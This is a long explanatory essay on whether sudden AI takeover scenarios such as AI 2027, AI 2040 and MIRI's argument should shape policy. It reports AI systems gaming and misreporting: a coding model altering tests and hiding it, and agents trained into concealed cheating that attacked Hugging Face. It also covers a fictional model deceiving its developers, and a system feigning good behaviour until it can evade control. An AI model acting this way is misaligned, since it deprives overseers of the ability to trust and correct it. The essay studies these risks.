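# Whether sudden AI takeover scenarios should guide policy, and how researchers have assessed them

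## What sudden takeover scenarios are and how they can be used in policy

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over decisions that matter to humanity, against people's wishes or without their consent. For example, AI systems might run a country's power grid, banks and weapons factories, with no official able to overrule them or switch them off. A sudden takeover scenario is a detailed account of how this could happen within days to a few years of AI reaching roughly human-level ability. If such an account is right, governments will have very little time to act once events begin, so they need to prepare measures beforehand. Those measures may be expensive and hold back useful technology, with no benefit if the account is wrong.

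People could also lose control gradually, with no single day on which power changes hands. Firms might let AI systems set prices and hire staff because the systems do it better and more cheaply, ministries might let them draft laws and divide budgets, and each step would look sensible to whoever took it. After twenty years, people may still hold the formal posts but decide very little. A scenario can also combine sudden and gradual elements. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, describes a takeover that takes only a few years, yet in the darker of its two endings people go on formally approving decisions that AI systems have in effect already made. For policy, the difference is mostly in how long governments have to respond. A government can watch a gradual shift, measure it and adjust its policies over several parliaments, but in a sudden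 takeover it would have only what it had prepared in advance.

### The main terms

Most takeover scenarios include the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and RAND (2025), an American policy research organisation, counts only economically useful cognitive work. An example would be a single system that did a week's work as well as an accountant, translator or programmer, and did equally well in most other desk jobs.

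High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a more demanding standard. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines it in its surveys as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A building firm would then prefer a machine for every job on the site, from structural calculations to plastering. Some older surveys used the same name for machines that could carry out most professions about as well as a typical person, so readers can't tell from the name alone which definition a survey used.

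Forecasts and policy recommendations both depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that researchers in a single survey gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also describe 2024 wargames in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had. AGI does not by itself imply a takeover, because a system might do most office work without pursuing any goals of its own. A system well short of AGI might still be dangerous in hacking or biology.

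Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, from physics to military strategy. A chess program that easily beats the world champion is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

In sudden scenarios, AGI usually leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster until progress no longer needs people. For example, an AI system might find in one year an improvement that would have taken human researchers two, and the improved system might find the next in six months. Whether the steps would keep getting shorter like this is disputed.

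Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff of less than a year would be fast, and one of thirty years would be slow. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff of about a year but treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, or about ten weeks to five years. A takeoff need not end in a takeover. In the scenario's alternative ending, the leading company slows down for a few months, changes its methods, and builds superintelligent systems that do what people want.

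### Where the idea came from

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated to 1965 by later writers), gave the argument its classic form. Good, a British statistician, reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design still better machines. He was as hopeful as he was fearful, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was much gloomier. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his claims on an internet mailing list. Two participants,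 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, returned to the subject in a long blog debate in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In April 2025, *AI 2027* added a month-by-month timeline, budgets and amounts of computing power to the argument.

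### Four kinds of text

People apply the word "scenario" to texts that make quite different claims, and a fair objection to one kind can miss another altogether.

Works of fiction are not predictions. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, manufactured workers rise up against the people who made them. Such stories tend to give machines human motives, such as resentment, because drama needs them. Researchers who worry about takeover are mostly concerned about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. The resemblance between their concern and a film plot is not evidence for or against it.

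A thought experiment isolates one step of an argument. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were capable enough, it would have reason to seize resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it make more paperclips. The example supports the claim that a system could be dangerous without malice, and is not a forecast that such a machine will exist. A critic therefore has to challenge the reasoning, for instance by denying that a real system would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

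A scenario forecast such as *AI 2027* describes one possible future in dated detail. *AI 2027* names predictive accuracy as its goal and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it claims less accuracy for its details than for its main points. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *50*) that the team wrote down roughly what it thought most likely on the largest points, such as the timing, whether the AI systems would share human goals, and how far governments would step in. It then filled in details that it considered individually improbable. He recalled that the particular goals the story gives its AI systems had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

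Lifland also described a difficulty in writing any scenario. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A scenario made up only of likely steps is therefore too uneventful, but making it realistic means adding specific surprises that will almost certainly not occur. Readers who check the details one by one are bound to find errors, which are weak evidence about whether the overall course was sensible.

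A scored forecast states a date or a probability that others can later check. Good made one when he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the second date has not yet passed. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, keeps its dated forecasts apart from the story and revises them. In April 2026 it reported that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Although the date is precise, the forecast will be awkward to score because companies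 do not face that choice in public.

One publication can mix these kinds. *AI 2027* tells a story and also includes numerical forecasts in a side panel and in its supplements. According to Lifland, the story's figures on computing power largely came from the forecasts. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff were written after the story and mostly explain the authors' reasoning, because changing the dates in the finished story would have taken too much work. The AI Futures Project has since used the same narrative form to make a recommendation. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and the team says explicitly that it is not a prediction.

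### Four ways to use a scenario in policy

A government can treat a scenario as a prediction and set its own timetable by it. A ministry that expected superintelligence by the end of 2027 would rush through emergency powers and might well drop a ten-year training programme. This use requires the most accuracy from a scenario, since the date has to be about right as well as the general direction. *AI 2027* offers limited support for it. The year 2027 was the modal forecast, meaning the single most likely year, which can still be improbable, and the median forecasts were somewhat later.

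Treating a scenario as a contingency to prepare for requires less certainty about how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the cases that defence planners work through, such as a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 2001. Planners prepare for these because they are plausible and would do great damage, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Similarly, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes. Some governments already work with scenarios of this general type. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. Ministries still need some estimate of probability because they must divide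 one budget among many contingencies, but a rough estimate may be enough.

Officials can also use a scenario to test a proposed rule, by asking whether the rule would work if those events happened. Or they can treat it as a warning that puts a neglected question on the agenda and reaches people who would not read a technical paper. Lifland said that the danger feels "more pressing or real" to readers in a scenario than in an abstract argument. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* for a similar reason, writing that nobody has a crystal ball but that such a text can help people notice important questions. However, readers may remember the year a scenario gives and forget the caveats. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that its authors do not know exactly when AGI will arrive.

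A scenario can be useful for testing a policy even if it fails as a prediction. Suppose a parliament is considering a law that requires companies to check AI models for dangerous abilities before public release. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its newest models for its own research before releasing them. In January 2027, its safety team finds that the latest model, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The proposed law would not yet have required any checks. Requiring them at the end of training would not help either, because OpenBrain updates this model every day and never finishes training it. A legislator who applied the bill to this scenario would see that the duty should begin with internal use and that the company should repeat the checks at intervals.

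The same story already looks doubtful as a prediction, judging by its lead author's own estimate. Its AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, but as of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a comparable milestone was mid-2028. By that estimate, a government that had timed its policy by the story would have acted more than a year too soon. The gap in the bill depends on whether companies use powerful models before releasing them, not on the year, and officials can find out whether they do by asking. Sarma and colleagues cite a July 2025 expert workshop whose participants broadly agreed that the leading companies already use their own systems to speed up research.

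Testing a rule against one story can expose a flaw, but it cannot show that the rule is sound, since another story might expose a different flaw. A failed test may also reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the story. Lifland recalled that the team tried for some time to write an ending in which a longer slowdown led to a good outcome, but found no version whose geopolitics seemed realistic. A year later, *AI 2040* included a much longer slowdown that depends on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, the condition that the earlier attempt had identified.

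Much criticism of takeover scenarios concerns their use as predictions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) objects to sweeping forecasts made with unwarranted certainty. He grants that existing systems can improve some of their own components, but he sees nothing in them close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If he is right, a government should not time its policies around an expected intelligence explosion and may have less reason to prepare for one, but the flaw in the release law would remain.

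Researchers and policy analysts hold three broad positions on what governments should do. Some think a sudden takeover is likely enough, and close enough, that AI policy should be based on preventing it. Others think the scenarios are too speculative to guide policy and that governments should instead address harms for which there is better evidence. A third group would plan for a takeover as one of several possibilities and prefer measures that would be useful in most of them.

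## The case for basing policy on a sudden takeover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has made the fullest argument for basing AI policy on the danger of a takeover. In *The Problem*, a long position statement, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The argument concerns superintelligence in general, so it does not depend on any one scenario or date.

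### MIRI's argument

Reduced to its main premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and progress will not stop at the human level. MIRI cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Hardware also favours machines, since a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

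2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers want. Engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They run an automatic process that adjusts a large neural network until its outputs score well, and they cannot yet read off from the network what goals it has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sugar, a good guide to nutrition only until people invented junk food. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described a current example in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. Users report that a coding model changed the tests instead of solving the problem, admitted the mistake, and then did it again while hiding its tracks.

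3. Power is useful for almost any goal, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. MIRI adds that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks has to be good at finding ways round obstacles, and people who might switch it off or change its goal are obstacles.

4. A far more capable system would win a conflict with people. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do about 200 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments take time, so their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster. It expects them to save time with simulations, and to work with microorganisms and very small machines, which they could test quickly.

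5. There is no second attempt. Engineers usually build something, watch it fail and fix it. MIRI argues that a system too weak to take over reveals little about how a stronger one would act once it had a real chance, because a system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until then.

MIRI concludes that governments should enforce a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. It thinks the research could take several generations. Rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, since a system built anywhere would threaten everyone. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development. They would track the chips it requires, confine the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who can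 order a shutdown. MIRI hopes the switch will appeal even to people who reject a ban, because officials could also use it in a smaller emergency, for instance if AI systems stuck in a loop slowed the internet.

The case for a halt depends most on the premise that there is no second attempt. People have made aircraft and many other dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. If developers could do the same with superintelligence, unreliable training would be a serious engineering problem, but strict testing and gradual release might be enough to deal with it. A halt becomes necessary if nobody could recover from the first failure.

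Recent evidence on this premise is mixed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. Developers can evidently see partial failures in weaker systems and learn from them, which counts against the strictest form of the premise. MIRI would reply that fixing those failures may only teach a system to behave well while people can still stop it. This reply is stronger if capability rises abruptly, because developers would then have few intermediate systems to study.

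Some readers accept most of the argument and still oppose a halt. The blogger at Bayesian Investor agrees that AI can pass the human level and that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but describes a halt as "both expensive and risky". The blogger's main disagreement with MIRI is over how hard it is to make an AI system pursue suitable goals.

MIRI's figure of 90 percent also requires great confidence at every step. If each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. An overall chance of 90 percent would require about 98 percent for each premise. A much lower overall figure might still justify a halt, since few people would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction if they could avoid it through sacrifices they could bear.

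### The comparison with chess

Critics often object that nobody can say how an AI system would actually defeat humanity. MIRI answers with a comparison to chess, quoting Stuart Russell, author of the most widely used AI textbook. Someone playing Stockfish, the top chess program, can be almost certain of losing but cannot say which piece will deliver checkmate. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play as well as it does.

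The comparison is a sound reply to the objection, because people can have good evidence about who will win without having any about how. For the same reason, refuting a single takeover story settles little. A critic might show that a laboratory would notice a suspicious order for DNA, but a more capable opponent would look for another route. MIRI adds that ignorance of the details does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning lottery numbers does not give a ticket a 50 percent chance of winning.

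The chess comparison is much weaker as evidence that an AI system would win. People know from a great many games that Stockfish beats them, but no superintelligence has ever fought a government. Chess players also start with equal forces, so skill decides the result. An AI system might start with no factories, soldiers or power stations, and run on computers that belong to someone else. A large enough material advantage can outweigh skill, as when a good club player beats a grandmaster who starts without a queen.

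Chess players also see the whole board and know the rules, while in the real world a clever plan can fail because of a fact nobody had measured. MIRI draws the opposite lesson, because real life allows far more kinds of move than chess, so people have more attacks to guard against and are more likely to miss one. Both points are reasonable, and the comparison with chess doesn't settle which matters more. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Lee says people on each side find the other side's intuition baffling.

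The comparison also assumes that the two sides are opponents. Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to. Chess has no bearing on whether training would produce a superintelligence opposed to people.

### The story told in *AI 2027*

MIRI declines to predict the steps of a takeover, but *AI 2027* describes one possible sequence. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent.

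In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-1 allows OpenBrain to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026 than it could without AI. By January 2027, Agent-2 allows the company to improve them three times as fast as it could without AI. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running. These speedups apply only to algorithms, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power keeps contributing at the same rate, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement doubles the pace of overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).

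In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and OpenBrain and the American government come to believe that they could lose the lead if they delay. Agent-3 automates most programming in March, and people increasingly manage teams of AI systems instead of writing code. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's researchers struggle to follow its work. They find signs that it has been deceiving them and that it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to the company. In October an insider tells the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

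The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the race ending, the committee fears DeepCent and carries on, making quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and by 2030 AI systems control enough of the economy and the armed forces to kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the few people who direct those systems hold enormous power. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

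The timing of the scenario's branching point matters to people who would base policy on a sudden takeover. By then, in October 2027, the decision rests with a handful of people who have incomplete evidence and a lead of only a few months over their rival. Almost any measure that would have given them better options, such as an agreement with China or outside inspection of OpenBrain's models, would have had to start well before that.

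### How the authors made it and what they claimed

The five authors had different backgrounds. Kokotajlo had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions about AI, in 2021. Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions, and Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, had worked on AI policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

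For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark results. From 2027, the forecasters raised their estimates above those trends because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. They called the earlier part "substantially more grounded" and warned that these feedback effects were much harder to predict. They also drew on outside reviewers and on tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies responding to events. These exercises can show whether a president or a chief executive would plausibly make a given choice, but they offer little evidence on whether AI will make research three times faster.

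*AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, hoped only that its story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a much wider range, expecting AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. A policy based on this range would need to be ready soon, but also to last for a decade in case the cycle started late.

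Some critics of *AI 2027* share its conclusion. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher speaking only for themselves praises the work and also expects AI to take control. The researcher considers 2028 the most likely year but puts the median date around 2030 or 2031, and expects the surprises that the story leaves out to cause delay on balance. The researcher also dismisses the slowdown ending as dependent on "wildly optimistic miracles" and expects the leading companies to be much closer together than in the story. If so, OpenBrain could not stop for several months to fix its systems without losing its lead, and slowing down would require an agreement among several companies.

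### *AI 2040* and the charge of selective optimism

Some readers complained that *AI 2027* described a disaster without saying what anyone should do about it. The AI Futures Project responded with *AI 2040*, which recommends a course it calls Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes the plan as "a wish list, a positive vision". *AI 2040* expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 without such a plan. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and each verifies that the other complies. They jointly control the supply of AI chips and audit data centres, and the threat of destroying computing hardware deters cheating.

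According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. AI research would continue under supervision, and people would hand over control to AI systems in 2040, once they had good reason to trust them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that economic output might double every year even during the slowdown. He calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

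Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to criticise and improve *AI 2040* before publication, objected to its form. His essay *Selective Optimism*, which Mowshowitz summarises, described the scenario as an optimistic forecast in which readers cannot easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. For example, the authors might think a handover in 2040 is desirable, or that it is the longest delay governments would accept. A legislator needs to know which, because in the second case the authors would welcome a slower handover if it became politically possible. Ngo also advised them to remove the later dates, since many people would remember little except the year in the title.

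Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover, and he defends the dates, arguing that a story of this kind needs them. The supplement answers Ngo's objection for people who consult it, but not for those who only hear that AI safety researchers recommend giving control to AI in 2040.

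A further objection, which Friedman makes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a scenario cannot test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis also gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The authors ask critics to compare the plan with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy", a phrase quoted in the essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify*. This is fair, since an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. But a government also has to consider what it would be left with if it tried and failed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, says a partial version would still help, especially if it included strong transparency and ways to verify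 what each side was doing. That claim matters more for policy than the scenario's happy ending, because a partial version is much more likely.

### A halt or a managed slowdown

MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree that superintelligence built in the next few years would probably end in disaster, but they disagree about how to use any extra time. Under Plan A, researchers would keep building somewhat stronger systems and use them to study how to control AI. Soares doubts that this would work, because he expects people who rely on AI for such research to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in the attempt because it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to stop altogether.

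The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown, its "Plan S", a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Its main worry is that governments would be hard to persuade and that a ban would become unstable over time. The choice between the plans therefore depends heavily on how long a treaty would last. If a ban collapsed after ten years, the race would start again and researchers would have studied only today's systems in the meantime. Researchers would know more if Plan A collapsed at the same point, but the world would also have stronger AI and far more computing power with which to race.

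The two sides also disagree about whether AI research should be open, as Plan A requires. In the discussion of the plan, one commenter objected that somebody might then publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, which controls on large data centres would not stop. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would slow the spread of dangerous methods but leave outsiders dependent on the companies' own accounts of their safety.

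Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. Some people who expect a slower loss of control also support a ban. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher on gradual disempowerment thinks AI could displace people either quickly or step by step, and wants an international ban in both cases.

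Christiano favours a managed slowdown. He thinks that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover, and that companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and oversight to slow down more sharply later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a version that leaves more to the industry. *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) explains that he wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, leading companies to agree limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek wider agreements with authoritarian ones. The newspaper supports a slowdown but notes suspicions that such agreements could turn into a cartel.

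Geoffrey Irving makes a case for a pause that relies less on confidence in any one argument. He is chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation, and previously held that post at the UK AI Security Institute, after working on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, which TIME published on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though he doesn't claim precision. The number reflects several basic disagreements about AI, which he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks decisions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, so he wants a pause now.

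Irving's argument requires that people would not learn enough in time by waiting, but unlike MIRI, he does not need to show that disaster is nearly certain. Waiting would look more reasonable if another two years of research could settle some of the disagreements while companies could still stop. Someone equally unsure about the same questions could choose 20 percent or 70, so his figure should not be read as a measurement.

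Irving is more hopeful than many that a slowdown could be arranged. In a June 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he said that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, would probably be enough. He added that none of the company heads wanted to hear this, because they were willing to slow down only if others did.

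## The case against basing policy on takeover scenarios

Critics of basing policy on takeover scenarios disagree with MIRI and the AI Futures Project on different points. Some doubt that companies will soon build AI capable enough to take over. Others expect very capable AI but doubt that its abilities would give it power over people. A third group accepts that AI could cause a disaster but thinks takeover scenarios are a poor guide to preventing it. Evidence against one of these views may not refute the others. If an AI system proved a famous theorem tomorrow, anyone who had called such proofs impossible would have to reconsider, but a hospital would have no new reason to let the system run its intensive care unit.

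### Doubts about capability

Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks an AI that escapes and kills millions is a distant prospect. "We are very far away," he says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, adding that an escaped virus worries him far more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

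In spring 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that *AI 2027* never explains how each system, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, gets its new abilities. Agent-2, for instance, improves by training on synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves. Marcus accepted that this works in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But nobody can check predictions about a drone war between India and Pakistan, or about the effect of a 30 percent tariff on the world economy, in the same way. He also criticized the forecasters for ignoring a long history of missed deadlines, such as the 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017.

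Marcus was writing before GPT-5, and some of his examples are out of date. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from autumn 2026, OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions. Even if the proofs are correct, Marcus's argument allows for rapid progress in some fields, including mathematics. Similar results in strategy or economic policy would weaken his argument much more. The Mint columnist notices the same unevenness from a customer's perspective, complaining that a bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

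Doubts about AI capability mostly concern timing, which limits what they imply for policy. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* underestimates the time left to prepare by years, if not decades. However, he says he cannot promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years, and warns that if people don't start preparing now, they won't be ready then either.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the fullest argument that this need not lead to a takeover. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of working life, but over decades and with people still in charge. They consider this the most likely course of events but don't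 give it a probability.

In their argument about speed, they separate several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns the methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and adoption spreads through society, a process called diffusion. Invention can be very fast, but safety testing, law and habit slow the later stages.

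Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples. The company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

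The same limits apply when a system has to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. So even if OpenBrain's AI systems made its research many times faster, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economy to change slowly.

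Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover. A hostile system would not have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt it if it could break into their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument about power.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is another tool, and the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI, not unaided people.

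Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of human control as two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to the loss of control. MIRI doubts that anyone could stop a superintelligence from gaining power, so it thinks everything depends on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining power, using methods that engineers already use, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, making important actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. For example, a hospital could let an AI system order routine drugs up to a fixed sum but give it no means of paying a new supplier or changing its own permissions.

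Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few practical tasks. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They think little can be learned from an experiment in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

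Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the paperclip machine would never get as far as running the world. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. MIRI replies that a capable system with the wrong goals would behave well while waiting for a chance to pursue them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but manageable engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it.

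The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. According to a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that nobody noticed, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. Early tests had evidently not filtered out the bad behaviour, and may have strengthened it. But the essay also attributes the attack to a poorly secured test environment, almost unlimited computing budgets and safeguards that OpenAI deliberately switched off. Those are failures of the external controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

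Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help keep such controls in place, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, disagrees, saying in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing more and more power to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in a war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address his most serious example. Their market argument also weakens as AI improves, since a firm whose system rarely makes mistakes has less reason to pay people to check it.

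Some people in the industry may want to give up control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses reports that it is a common view inside Anthropic that some decisions should be handed to superintelligent systems, though he records denials and opposition from people at the leading companies. If a company handed over decisions on purpose, limits on what an AI system can seize would be of little use.

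### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience by limiting harm whatever its source. They prefer this to what they call nonproliferation, which limits who may have powerful AI. Examples include licences for building AI, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because the methods for building powerful AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper.

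They also think restrictions could create the fragility they are meant to prevent. If a government licensed only three companies, hospitals, banks and power stations would all depend on the same three models. A flaw in one model could expose all its users at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The theft of a single model could undo the policy, and governments might by then have neglected other defences, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

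Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two approaches conflict. Encouraging open models would spread power more widely and give defenders better tools, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps least with open models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

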